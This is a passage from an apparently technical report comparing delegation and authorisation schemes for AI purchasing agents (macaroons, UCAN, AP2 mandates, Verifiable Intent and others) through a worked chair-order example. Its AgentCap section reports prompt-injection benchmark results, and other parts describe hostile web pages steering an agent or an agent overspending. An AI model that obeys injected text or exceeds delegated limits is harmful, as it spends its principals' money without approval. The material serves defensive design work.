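6. The freight agent books the slot through that proxy, and the supplier logs the request under the freight agent's identity.

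The supplier can now cut off the freight agent without affecting the purchasing agent, and it knows which of them introduced the other. The agents' code does not have to change, and a capability is still the only way to reach the order record. This answers the kind of complaint Leichter makes, although it is an extension.

Horton only partly resolves the chair dispute. It assigns responsibility for using a reference, but a party can use a reference without anyone having approved that particular use. Horton identifies parties by their keys, so the supplier needs some other reason to connect a key with a company. The record is also the supplier's own log. Miller and colleagues designed the protocol to help each party decide how to treat the others in future, and in the protocol's basic form the freight agent does not sign its requests, so an outsider has no signatures to check.

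### A macaroon with one added limit

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are bearer tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Capability designers call this narrowing attenuation. This works because a macaroon uses a chain of shared-key authentication codes, in which each code serves as the key for the next. An OAuth client, by contrast, has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token.

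Suppose on Monday the network issues Mara's software a macaroon for placing orders, and the software adds her €6,000 limit before giving the macaroon to the agent.

1. The network picks a secret root key *K* and an identifier *id*, such as "order grant 17". It computes *s₀* = HMAC(*K*, *id*), where HMAC is a standard shared-key code, and sends *id* and *s₀* to Mara's software.
2. The software writes the limit *c₁*, "total_eur <= 6000", and computes *s₁* = HMAC(*s₀*, *c₁*). It gives the agent *id*, *c₁* and *s₁*, but keeps *s₀* back.
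3. On Wednesday the agent sends all three with the order.
4. A verifier that holds *K* recomputes *s₀* from *id*, then *s₁* from *s₀* and *c₁*. If the result matches and €5,800 is within the limit, it accepts the order.

To remove the limit, the agent would need *s₀*, which it cannot work out from *s₁*. It can add limits by using *s₁* as the next key. For example, it could restrict the token to one supplier before handing it to a checkout agent.

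An arbitrator who receives *id*, *c₁* and *s₁* needs *K* to check them, and anyone who can check the macaroon could also have made it, as with any shared-key code. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) therefore calls every verifier a potential forger. The network could keep *K* to itself and check tokens on the suppliers' behalf, but then the arbitrator would have to trust the network, as with an opaque OAuth token. Even then, the network's check would not cover the order itself, or show who added the €6,000 limit, because any holder could have added it.

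Macaroons also allow a limit that another service must confirm has been met, such as "the firm's approval system agrees". The approval system confirms this by issuing its own macaroon, but that doesn't give the supplier the proof it lacks. The key for checking the second macaroon is stored in encrypted form inside the original token, and whoever holds *K* can recover that key and forge the confirmation. The claim that a capability leaves no portable proof is therefore correct for macaroons.

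### Designs that outsiders can check

The claim is only partly right for Biscuit, UCAN and ZCAP, which use true signatures instead of shared-key codes. Anyone with the right public keys can check the grant, but the supplier can link it to these 40 chairs only if the agent signs each request.

In Biscuit, the issuer signs the first block of the token and includes a fresh private key. The holder uses that key to sign a new block of limits, and creates another key for the next holder. An outsider can check each signature in turn, starting with the issuer's public key. But the intermediate keys are disposable and don't identify anyone, and a basic Biscuit is still a bearer token with no signature over the request.

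UCAN and ZCAP bind each grant to the recipient's key, and the recipient signs each use. A UCAN signature covers the command and its arguments, such as the quantity and the price, while a ZCAP signature covers the web request, including a fingerprint of its content. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), written for DIF, compares these two designs with OAuth and several others. The working group agreed on the draft on 17 November, but DIF's steering committee has yet to approve it. The draft also covers KYA-OS, a specification from a DIF working group that puts each ZCAP grant inside a verifiable credential, a standard format for signed claims.

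| Design | Who can check the grant? | Does the agent sign each use? | Where Mara's €6,000 limit would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Only a holder of the root key | No | An added limit |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | No | A rule in Datalog, a small logic language |
| UCAN | Anyone with the keys in the chain | Yes, with the arguments | A policy on the arguments |
| ZCAP | Anyone with the keys in the chain | Yes, with a fingerprint of the content | A slot for conditions that current deployments leave unused |
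| KYA-OS | Anyone who can also fetch the chain from a registry | Yes, and the server signs its response | A standard "MaxAmount" condition |

The designs also differ in how well the evidence survives. A ZCAP request carries its whole chain of grants, so a supplier that keeps the request also has the evidence. UCAN may refer to earlier grants by their fingerprints, in which case somebody has to store the grants separately. With KYA-OS, an arbitrator can check the evidence only if the registry still exists and has kept the record.

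### The chair order as a signed capability

UCAN suits the chair order best, because it can test Mara's limits against the details of the order. A chain of grants starts with the owner of the resource, and here the resource is the firm's power to buy things. Suppose the firm has already signed a grant that lets Mara place orders of up to €10,000. On Monday she signs a narrower one for her agent. With readable names in place of keys, and without some technical fields, it might look like this:

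```json
{
  "iss": "mara",
  "aud": "purchasing-agent",
  "sub": "buying-firm",
  "cmd": "/order/create",
  "pol": [
    ["==", ".item", "office chair"],
    ["<=", ".quantity", 40],
    ["<=", ".total_eur", 6000]
  ],
  "exp": 1789149600
}
```

The fields identify who grants the authority, who receives it and whose authority it is. The grant expires on Friday at 18:00 UTC. On Wednesday the agent signs its €5,800 order and attaches both grants. The supplier checks the agent's signature, confirms that the order is within Mara's limits, and then confirms that the firm had given her at least that much authority.

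An arbitrator can repeat these checks months later without help from the supplier or a network.

| Question | Macaroon | UCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | At most an account in the network's records | The holder of the key that the firm recognised as Mara's |
| What exactly? | Orders of up to €6,000, if a holder of the root key confirms it | Up to 40 office chairs for at most €6,000, with the exact order under the agent's signature |
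| When? | Nothing, unless someone added a time limit | An expiry date, but no independent proof of when Mara signed or whether she later revoked the grant |
| Through whom? | No record of who held or narrowed the token | From the firm to Mara to the agent, by key |
| Can an outsider check? | Only by trusting a holder of the root key | Yes, given separate evidence of whose keys they are |

Most of the remaining work is in the last row, because a chain of signatures cannot establish that the first key belongs to the firm. Some identifiers are the public key itself, so nobody has to look the key up, but they contain no information about who owns the key.

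The chair order also shows a weakness in the theory. Capabilities prevent confused deputies by tying permission to a named thing, but on Monday Mara could not name the supplier. Her grant covers any supplier, so a dishonest web page could still steer the agent to a bad one without exceeding her €6,000 limit. Zagidulin and Caballero acknowledge that protection is coarser when a capability covers a whole set of resources. Deville reports a related objection from Nicola Gallo, who co-chairs DIF's working group on AI agents. An agent that books a rental car may later need to cancel that booking, but nobody could have named the booking in advance, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. The rental company can solve this by issuing a capability for that booking once it exists. No similar fix works for the chair purchase, because Mara also delegated the choice of supplier.

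### How the Decentralized Identity Foundation scores the designs

Zagidulin and Caballero score each design on seven required criteria. UCAN and ZCAP get a "yes" on five: narrowing by the holder, resistance to confused deputies, chaining, checking across organisations, and revocation. They get only "partial" on expressing policies and on accountability, which Zagidulin and Caballero define as the ability to distinguish an agent from the person or organisation behind it. An auditor can always see which key granted authority to which, but neither format indicates whether a key belongs to an agent or to a legal entity.

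OAuth does better on accountability, where it gets a "yes" if the client proves its identity with a private key. KYA-OS also gets a "yes", because it names a responsible party at the start of the chain. It gets only a "partial" on checking across organisations, because it relies on a registry, and on revocation, because the holder of a grant cannot revoke it. The specification is also ambiguous about who the responsible party is. One part defines it as whoever answers for the agent, while another requires it to be the resource owner if the credential names one. In a purchase from an outside supplier, these could be two different companies.

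The criteria lean towards capabilities. They largely follow a list by Marc Stiegler, who belongs to the capability school, and the contributors include Karp, one of Horton's designers. DIF is also scoring one of its own specifications. The low marks for accountability are more convincing than the high marks elsewhere because they go against the evaluators' preferences. Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that capabilities should carry the authority, with an identity system at the start of the chain to connect the first key to a person or organisation. They add that no standard currently lets any two of the layers they recommend interoperate.

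### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), from March 2026, uses an ordinary signed token for a single step and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The person or system that starts the task signs a first block with permissions, a budget and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that passes the task on adds a block that narrows the permissions and gives a reason. At the end, the agent that did the work may add a block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result. Prakash claims that the finished token shows who authorised the action and which agents the authority passed through.

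On an Apple M3 Max computer, the Rust version of AIP checked a single-step token in 0.049 milliseconds on average and a chain of five delegations in 0.745. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. All traffic stayed on one machine, so the results do not cover delays between data centres, but they are strong evidence that signed chains are not too slow for agents.

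The security result is weaker than it looks. AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six. The other two were delegating beyond the maximum depth and delegating without a stated reason, so they tested whether AIP enforces rules that ordinary tokens do not have.

The tests did not check whether an outsider could establish who approved an action. In Prakash's walkthrough, the first signature comes from "the human's system", and an arbitrator would need to know how that system obtained the human's agreement. A copied token still works until it expires unless the connection itself prevents reuse, although Prakash calls the tokens "invocation-bound". The budget would not have helped with the chairs either, because the verifier checks only that the declared figure is not negative and leaves other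 software to track actual spending.

Prakash also compares AIP with its rivals, crediting AIP with all seven desirable properties and no rival with more than four. The rating seems unfair to UCAN. Prakash faults it for depending on blockchains and lacking conditional policies, but the version that DIF evaluated can use keys that need no outside lookup and has a policy syntax.

### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, test whether capabilities can contain an agent that hostile text has misled. The agent proposes each action, and a separate policy engine decides whether to sign a short-lived token for it. A gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. An agent can delegate a token only under these conditions, where the symbols with a prime mark belong to the new token:

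*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*

At each delegation, the action *a* and the resource *r* stay the same, the budget *b* cannot increase, the expiry time *e* cannot move later, and the number of further delegations *d* must decrease, so every chain of delegations ends. The budget counts calls, so a budget of one permits a single order but does not limit its price.

AgentCap also checks where important details came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, the engine blocks the payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured the effect on two collections of simulated tasks with planted malicious instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

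| Workload and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

This is good evidence for the capability school's central claim about misuse. Each condition ran only once, but most of the drops in attack success are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them. AgentCap also blocked legitimate work, mainly on InjecAgent. A bigger reservation is that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and the user tasks. They froze the policies before the runs, but few firms know that much about what their staff will ask an agent to do.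 Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used details the policies had failed to protect.

If the firm's policy protected the supplier's name, AgentCap would have refused the chair order, because the agent found the supplier on the web and Mara never mentioned it. That might have been the right result. If the order had gone through, the token would show that the firm's policy engine allowed it and contain a reference to the engine's audit record. The firm could hardly dismiss its own engine's signature, but the supplier might never see that signature, since the token only has to reach the gateway. The token would also contain a declared purpose, which the model, not Mara, supplies.

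### A capability that its issuer cannot deny

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, come closer to what the supplier needs. In their proposal, the user's private key signs the first capability. They also want to prevent the issuer of a token from later denying that they issued it. A separate wallet holds the agents' keys, so that hostile text cannot cause the language model to reveal them.

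Their example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $5,000. The user signs a capability that allows a coordinating agent to have other agents reserve flights and hotels but not pay for them. The coordinator then shows the user the whole plan and asks for permission to book. If the user agrees, the coordinator replaces the earlier tokens with new ones that allow payment of exact amounts. In the case of the chairs, this second step would let Mara approve the supplier and the price, just as an OAuth request sent to her phone on Wednesday would.

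An arbitrator would most like to see that second approval. In the example, though, the user signs the general grant, and the coordinator issues the tokens with the exact amounts. Subramanian and Sengupta also expect services such as banks to have registered the user's public key in advance, which a supplier new to the firm would not have done.

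## Signed mandates and receipts, and the case for the person's own signature

The third remedy is for Mara to sign her approval with her own private key. The signed statement, called a mandate, can cover the exact order on Wednesday or set limits on Monday that any later order must meet.

The best argument for this remedy is that, if only Mara can use her key, the network, the agent's vendor and the supplier can't forge a mandate from her. The network has a reason to defend its consent screen, and the vendor has a reason to defend its logs because it may have to answer for the agent's mistakes. Mara's signature can also still be checked if the network closes down or deletes its consent records.

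A mandate protects the buyer too. If the agent had ordered 400 chairs, a signed limit of 40 would be Mara's best evidence that she hadn't approved the other 360.

The UCAN grant that Mara signed for the chairs already has most of these strengths. Payment protocols add the supplier's signed offer, rules about the screen that shows Mara the terms, and signed receipts for what happened afterwards.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

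Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Google released that version as it handed the protocol to FIDO, the industry body behind passkeys. Articles about the first version describe Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, but version 0.2 is different, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks agent payments.

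It has two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate, which goes to the seller, covers what the agent buys. A Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, covers how the agent pays. Either type can be closed, meaning it approves one particular transaction, or open, meaning it sets limits for a transaction that doesn't exist yet.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. If the supplier takes the firm's company card, the chair order might fill them like this:

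| AP2 role | In the chair order | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Mara's purchasing agent | Finds the chairs and drafts the mandates |
| Trusted Surface | An approval screen on Mara's phone | Shows her the terms and obtains her consent |
| Merchant | The supplier | Signs the offer and checks the Checkout Mandate |
| Credential Provider | A digital wallet that holds the firm's card | Checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token |
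| Merchant Payment Processor | The supplier's card processor | Checks that the token fits this purchase |

The Trusted Surface must not use a language model, and every check must run in deterministic code. But one company may play several or all of the roles, so five roles do not guarantee five independent witnesses.

### When Mara approves the final order

Suppose that the agent finds the supplier on Wednesday and then asks Mara. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the "Human Present" sequence.

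1. **Offer.** The agent fills a cart, and the supplier returns a signed checkout for 40 chairs at €145 each, €5,800 in total.
2. **Draft.** The agent selects the firm's card, drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. **Approval.** The screen shows Mara the terms. She confirms who she is, for example with a fingerprint, and consents.
4. **Signature.** The Trusted Surface signs both mandates with a key that AP2 calls *user_sk* and returns them to the agent.
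5. **Payment token.** The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks it, may share it with the card network, and releases a token for this payment.
6. **Order.** The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which verifies the mandate against the current cart and starts the payment.
7. **Processing.** The card processor verifies the Payment Mandate and confirms that it belongs to this checkout.
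8. **Receipts.** The processor signs a Payment Receipt, and the supplier signs a Checkout Receipt with the order number.

Hashes, the fingerprints from the earlier examples, link these documents. Let *J* be the supplier's signed checkout and *H* the hash function. Both mandates contain the same value, *h* = *H*(*J*), labelled "checkout_hash" in the Checkout Mandate and "transaction_id" in the Payment Mandate. If the supplier later produces a checkout at €154 a chair, its hash will not equal *h*, so it will not match the mandates. Each receipt also contains the hash of its corresponding mandate. An arbitrator can therefore start from a receipt and work back to the terms that Mara approved.

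The payment companies can check the amount and the value *h* without seeing what the firm bought. To keep the purchase private, merchants are to sign offers under AP2 with a method that produces a different signature each time. Otherwise, an outsider could ask the supplier for quotes on likely carts and look for a matching hash.

If the supplier refuses the order, it must still return a signed receipt with an error code. The agent's vendor then cannot claim that the supplier accepted the order.

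This version gives the supplier nearly everything it lacked. The mandate covers the supplier's name, the quantity and the price, and the supplier can keep the whole set of documents itself. Two separate problems are what can be inferred from the signature about Mara's state of mind and whether the terms on her screen matched the signed terms.

### Whose key is the user's key?

AP2 allows two models, which its *Agent Authorization* calls the User Credential model and the Trusted Agent Provider model. One of them lacks the main advantage of a personal signature.

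With a User Credential, an outside issuer such as a bank vouches in advance for a public key. The Trusted Surface holds the matching private key and signs with it when Mara approves. The agent's vendor cannot sign for her, and she can use the same credential with several agents. The arbitrator still relies on the issuer, because under AP2 the issuer is supposed to ensure that the Trusted Surface signs only after proper consent. But the issuer doesn't have to keep a record of each purchase.

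With a Trusted Agent Provider, the agent's vendor shows Mara the terms in its own application and then signs the mandate with its own key. AP2 requires the vendor to keep that key out of the agent's reach. Even so, the mandate is the vendor's statement that Mara approved, just as the OAuth token was the network's. The vendor is probably less reliable than the network, because the dispute may be about its own product.

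AP2's sample mandates for absent users carry the key label "agent-provider-key-1", so they follow this second model. An arbitrator told that a purchase has a "user-signed mandate" should find out whose key made the signature before reading the terms.

For a company purchase, a card credential can connect Mara to a card, but proving that she has the power to bind the firm requires separate evidence.

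### When Mara signs limits on Monday

In the "Human Not Present" sequence, Mara approves open mandates and leaves the rest to the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to first repeat back what it thinks she wants to buy, so she can correct any misreading before it becomes a signed limit.

1. On Monday the agent drafts the limits, and the Trusted Surface shows them to Mara. After her approval, it signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate with *user_sk*.
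2. Both mandates contain the agent's public key in a field called "cnf", short for confirmation. A thief who copies the mandates cannot use them without the agent's private key, *agent_sk*.
3. On Wednesday the agent gets the supplier's signed checkout. It drafts closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with *agent_sk*. Each one includes a hash of the open mandate on which it relies.
4. The agent sends both Payment Mandates, open and closed, to the wallet. It sends both Checkout Mandates to the supplier.
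5. Each recipient checks that Monday's signature is valid, that Wednesday's signature comes from the key Mara approved, and that the transaction meets every limit.
6. The payment and the receipts then follow as before.

A limit that the recipient does not recognise counts as a failure. The recipient can answer with the error "unresolved_constraint", and the agent can then bring Mara back to approve the closed mandates herself. AP2 therefore has working versions of Yossif's requirements to fail closed and to return boundary cases to the principal.

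Mara can also keep some limits private. If she had approved a list of five suppliers, the agent would reveal only the entry for the supplier it chose, and that supplier would not learn the names of the other four.

### A mandate for forty chairs

Mara's instruction is hard to write in AP2's standard vocabulary. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two limits, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items with a product code and quantity for each. On Monday, Mara doesn't know the supplier or the product code. The quantity also has to match exactly, so an order for 38 chairs would fail, and so would one for 40 chairs with a free footrest on a separate line.

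AP2 lets others define new limits if they specify each limit's name, its fields and a method for testing it. The two open mandates below use an invented limit called "example.category_limit". They show readable names in place of keys and hashes, and omit some technical fields.

```json
[
  {
    "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      {
        "type": "example.category_limit",
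        "category": "office chair",
        "max_quantity": 40
      }
    ],
    "cnf": "purchasing-agent-key",
    "exp": 1789149600
  },
  {
    "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
    "constraints": [
      {
        "type": "payment.amount_range",
        "currency": "EUR",
        "max": 600000
      },
      {
        "type": "payment.reference",
        "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-checkout-mandate"
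      }
    ],
    "payment_instrument": "company-card",
    "cnf": "purchasing-agent-key",
    "exp": 1789149600
  }
]
```

The "vct" field holds the type and version of each mandate. The amount is in cents, as AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires, although the example on the same page uses "100.50". A programmer who copied the example could set Mara's limit at €60.

On Wednesday the supplier, the wallet and the card processor compare the order with the mandates:

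| Field | Mara's limit | Wednesday's order | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's key | The purchasing agent's | Signature from that key | Supplier and wallet | Pass |
| Category | Office chair | "Office chair", according to the supplier | Supplier | Pass |
| Quantity | At most 40 | 40 | Supplier | Pass |
| Amount | At most 600,000 cents | 580,000 cents | Wallet | Pass |
| Currency | Euro | Euro | Wallet | Pass |
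| Card | The firm's card | The firm's card | Wallet | Pass |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 UTC | Wednesday, 14:02 UTC | Supplier and wallet | Pass |
| Reference | Mara's Checkout Mandate | The same mandate | Card processor | Pass |
| Supplier | None | A supplier new to the firm | Nobody | Not tested |
| Unit price | None | €145 | Nobody | Not tested |

The order passes if the supplier's software recognises the invented limit. If it doesn't recognise "example.category_limit", it has to treat the limit as failed, and Mara would still get a request for approval on Wednesday. Sellers have to agree on any limit more expressive than AP2's own before it can spare anyone these requests.

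AP2 checks the final charge, so the amount check also settles whether Mara's limit includes VAT. If the €145 price excluded VAT at 20%, the charge would be €6,960 and the wallet would refuse it, even if Mara had meant the limit to apply before tax.

The supplier's half of the evidence lacks the €6,000 limit, which is in the Payment Mandate sent to the wallet and the card processor. This is useful while the agent is bargaining, because the supplier can't see how much Mara is willing to pay. In a dispute, though, the supplier needs one of the payment companies, or the agent, to produce the other half. The AP2 specification doesn't cover retention periods or most retrieval arrangements, but AP2's *Implementation Considerations* explains that the parties need to store the original encoded mandates so that an investigator can recompute the hashes.

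### What a signed limit leaves open

A signed final order shows that Mara's key approved this supplier and this price. Signed limits show only that her key approved in advance a set of orders that includes this one. That set is probably larger than she imagined. For example, an order of one chair for €6,000 would pass every test in the table. A maximum unit price would exclude that order, but Mara would have to think of setting one.

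A bigger worry is that, as with limits in an OAuth token, the agent could order 40 chairs from each of two suppliers without either payment exceeding the limit. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse such a mandate unless the first attempt returned a rejection receipt, but that rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the agent's conduct is in question. The *Implementation Considerations* page suggests placing the agent's key behind deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it, which is better than relying on the language model.

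Mara could also add AP2's "budget" limit, which is meant for mandates an agent may use repeatedly. Whoever checks the Payment Mandate then has to keep a running total. The wallet is better placed to do this than an OAuth network, because it can count every payment made through it. Its total would still leave out any payments the agent made through a second wallet.

A mandate's duration also matters more when the mandate sets limits. Mara's lasts from Monday to Friday, but AP2's sample open mandate lasts an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. If Mara leaves the firm on Tuesday, her signature will still pass verification on Wednesday. AP2 recommends that the agent give users a way to manage active mandates, but the supplier's listed checks do not include whether the user has withdrawn one.

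For the chairs, the final signature is the better choice whenever Mara can be reached. Limits make more sense for small repeat orders, or where a delay would lose the purchase. Many consumers may also prefer the final signature for now. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

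### "Comfortable chairs"

Suppose Mara had asked for 40 comfortable chairs. Her signature on that request would prove that she wanted comfort, but no program could decide from the order whether the chairs qualified. Two honest verifiers could disagree, which violates Yossif's requirement that every verifier reach the same verdict.

The agent could replace "comfortable" with something testable, such as adjustable armrests or an average customer rating of at least 4.5. Mara would then have approved a rating, and a highly rated chair can still hurt her colleagues' backs. The supplier could instead state in its signed checkout that the chairs are comfortable. A verifier could confirm that the supplier had made this claim, which is useful if the firm wants its money back, but not that the chairs are comfortable.

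AP2's documentation includes a request with the same problem, for two concert tickets under $1,000 and close to the main stage. The price can be tested, but someone has to decide which seats or rows count as "close". The documentation allows a merchant to bring the user back if the merchant isn't sure it can meet the request, for instance because the user named no specific product.

Conditions other than "comfortable" can also be hard to check. "The cheapest suitable chairs" has a definite answer in principle, but a single order doesn't show a verifier what other suppliers were charging on Wednesday. Checking "Ask me before using a new supplier" requires the firm's list of past suppliers. A verifier can test such conditions only if someone it trusts provides the missing facts.

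Card companies have begun to write this limit into their terms. American Express announced in April that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, once the agent has sent it the customer's authenticated intent. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026) reports that customers may not be able to claim where the intent is subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". "Comfortable" would probably count as subjective too. The exclusion is good evidence that American Express doesn't expect a signature to resolve vague instructions.

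### Approval of a purchase, or identity of an agent

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, is close to AP2 in design. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, it provides cryptographic evidence that an agent's actions were within the scope that a person delegated. Legal Context Protocol, a secondary account, describes three layers:

- **Identity.** The card issuer signs a credential that connects the customer to a card. It lasts about a year.
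- **Intent.** The customer signs the approval and its limits. It lasts about 15 minutes for an immediate purchase, and between 24 hours and 30 days for one the agent makes alone.
- **Action.** If the agent is acting alone, it signs what it did.

For the chairs, the second layer could easily stay valid from Monday to Friday. The first layer is more important as evidence because the card issuer vouches for Mara, so the agent's vendor doesn't have to. *Legal Context Protocol* also lists merchant categories among the possible limits. If the final specification keeps them, Mara could approve "office furniture sellers" without naming a particular one.

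The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* adds that when the customer is present, the record confirms that she approved the cart. When she is absent, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead helps merchants identify agents. *Introduction and Taxonomy*, part of an online survey of agent payments, reports that Visa announced it in October 2025 and stressed the need to tell legitimate agents from bots and fraudsters. An agent signs its web requests under RFC 9421, and the merchant checks the signatures with a registered public key. The protocol can also carry data that help a merchant recognise a returning customer. But recognising Mara is not evidence that she approved anything. If her agent went out of control and ordered 400 chairs, its requests would still carry a valid signature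 from a recognised agent.

| Design | What a valid signature shows | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, User Credential | Mara's key approved the order, or limits for it | The credential's issuer |
| AP2, Trusted Agent Provider | The agent's vendor states that Mara approved | The vendor |
| Verifiable Intent | Mara's key approved the order, or limits for it | The card issuer |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A recognised agent sent the request | The registry that lists the agent's key |

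A merchant might reasonably want both evidence of the agent's identity, to help decide whether to admit the agent at all, and the mandate, to help collect payment.

### Signing the operator's instructions

Outside payments, a user may worry less about price than about the company that runs the agent. Suppose that company told Mara's agent on Monday to find the cheapest suitable supplier, and on Wednesday to prefer suppliers that pay the company a commission. Mara's limits would not have changed, and an order placed on Wednesday could still meet all of them.

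Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a signed record that also covers those instructions. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft (version -10, 13 June) from a company called Authproof and has no standing as a standard. Its "receipt" is created before the action, whereas AP2's receipts are created after it.

1. The operator, here the vendor, states the instructions that it will give the agent, and the software computes their hash.
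2. Mara signs the hash together with the allowed and forbidden actions, a time window, and boundaries that no later instruction from the operator can override.
3. The signed receipt goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. The log's clock, and not Mara's, sets the official time.
4. The agent has to check each action against the receipt, and anything that the receipt does not list is off limits. An extra action needs a small receipt of its own, which refers to the first.

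The log gives the arbitrator independent proof of when Mara signed, which the UCAN example lacked. The draft also describes a trial run in which the agent works in a sandbox without access to real resources. Mara can then see what it tries to use before she signs, which is easier than guessing.

The hash reveals a change only to someone who has the instructions that the agent actually received on Wednesday, and the operator could hand over Monday's text instead. Nelson's claim that the public log can prove any departure from the operator's instructions without further trust is therefore too strong. An optional feature binds the receipt to a measurement of the model, its settings and its system prompt. Inside secure hardware, that measurement would make such a substitution much harder to hide, but the arbitrator would then have to trust the hardware.

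The basic protocol also cannot express the €6,000 limit on the chairs, because each allowed action consists only of an operation and a resource, such as writing to an order system. The limit would need an extension. Placing it in the receipt's general metadata would not work, because verifiers ignore metadata keys they do not recognise.

### Proving that Mara may sign for her firm

Mara's signature binds her firm only if the firm gave her authority to sign for it. x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, lets a website or API ask an agent for proof of a person's identity, organisation or signing authority, according to Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*. The agent presents a credential, and the service checks the issuer, the claim, the scope and the action before it proceeds.

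The supplier could have used x401 on Wednesday to ask whether Mara may place orders for the firm. The answer would be only as reliable as the issuer behind it, and each service decides which issuers to accept. x401 is meant to work alongside AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which record approval of the purchase.

The Authority Protocol also checks whether the power still exists at the time of payment. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe it in a paper dated 1 September. All five are executives of ChainIT, which sells the products involved. They argue that the problem is older than AI agents, since a finance director can also act on a delegation that the company has since changed. The protocol would handle the chair order roughly as follows:

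1. The system computes a digest, or hash, of the exact transaction, including the payer, the payee, the amount and the currency.
2. It consults the firm's current authority record, which states who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose approval. Each change to the record creates a new version.
3. A new payee takes the order outside the agent's delegated limits, so a person with the necessary authority has to approve that exact digest with a biometric check.
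4. The system reserves €5,800 of the budget, so a second order cannot use the same money.
5. It issues a credential that works once, for this transaction only. The payment system uses it up when it commits the payment.
6. The system seals a record of the decision and the result.

This design handles several cases that a signed mandate alone does not. If the firm had removed Mara's authority on Tuesday, the payment would stop on Wednesday. The reservation would block the second order for 40 chairs, and the new supplier would be referred to a person before any money moved.

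The drawback is that the evidence again depends on a central system. The approver's digest shows what that person agreed to, but the arbitrator has to rely on the firm's record and ChainIT's software to show that the authority was current. Like any log, that record would be stronger evidence for the supplier than for the firm that keeps it.

### Specifications, pilots and live use

Most of this technology exists as specifications and demonstrations.

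| Proposal | Specification | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Version 0.2, now with FIDO | Early pilots |
| Verifiable Intent | Draft 0.1, now with FIDO | Planned for Mastercard's Agent Pay |
| Delegation Receipt Protocol | Individual Internet-Draft, version -10 | Open-source code and a hosted service |
| x401 | Public specification, which Proof plans to submit to FIDO | Circle, a stablecoin company, calls itself an early adopter |
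| Authority Protocol | Company paper | ChainIT intends its payment platform to enforce it |
| American Express's Intent Intelligence | Published on 13 October 2026 | No live integrations |

The AP2 rating comes from Lumar, a software vendor that tracks such protocols. As of 28 July 2026, Lumar knew of no verified production deployment of AP2 by a third party. AP2 and Verifiable Intent may also change, because a FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop both, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue on online payments* (2026).

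Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce* relays a Mastercard blog post reporting that banks across Europe have completed controlled, live agent payments, using passkeys to authenticate the customer. ING, Worldline and Mastercard also carried out a transaction in which every part of the payment flow was in Europe. The article gives no payment volumes. These trials are good evidence that the payment systems can process an agent's purchase, but weak evidence about disputes, because everyone involved wanted the payment to succeed. In the chair case, the buying firm would prefer the mandate to fail.

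Somebody also has to keep the mandates and produce them when a dispute begins. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has proposed Intent Services, through which payment companies could register a customer's approved intent and retrieve it before, during or after a transaction. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes the proposal as a technical consultation that nobody has to adopt yet. Such a service would solve the chair supplier's problem of how to obtain the Payment Mandate. If it stored Mara's original signed mandate, the arbitrator could check the mandate without trusting the service, but if it stored only an entry stating that she had approved up to €6,000, the supplier would again have to rely on someone else's log.

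## What payment rules and contract law accept as proof

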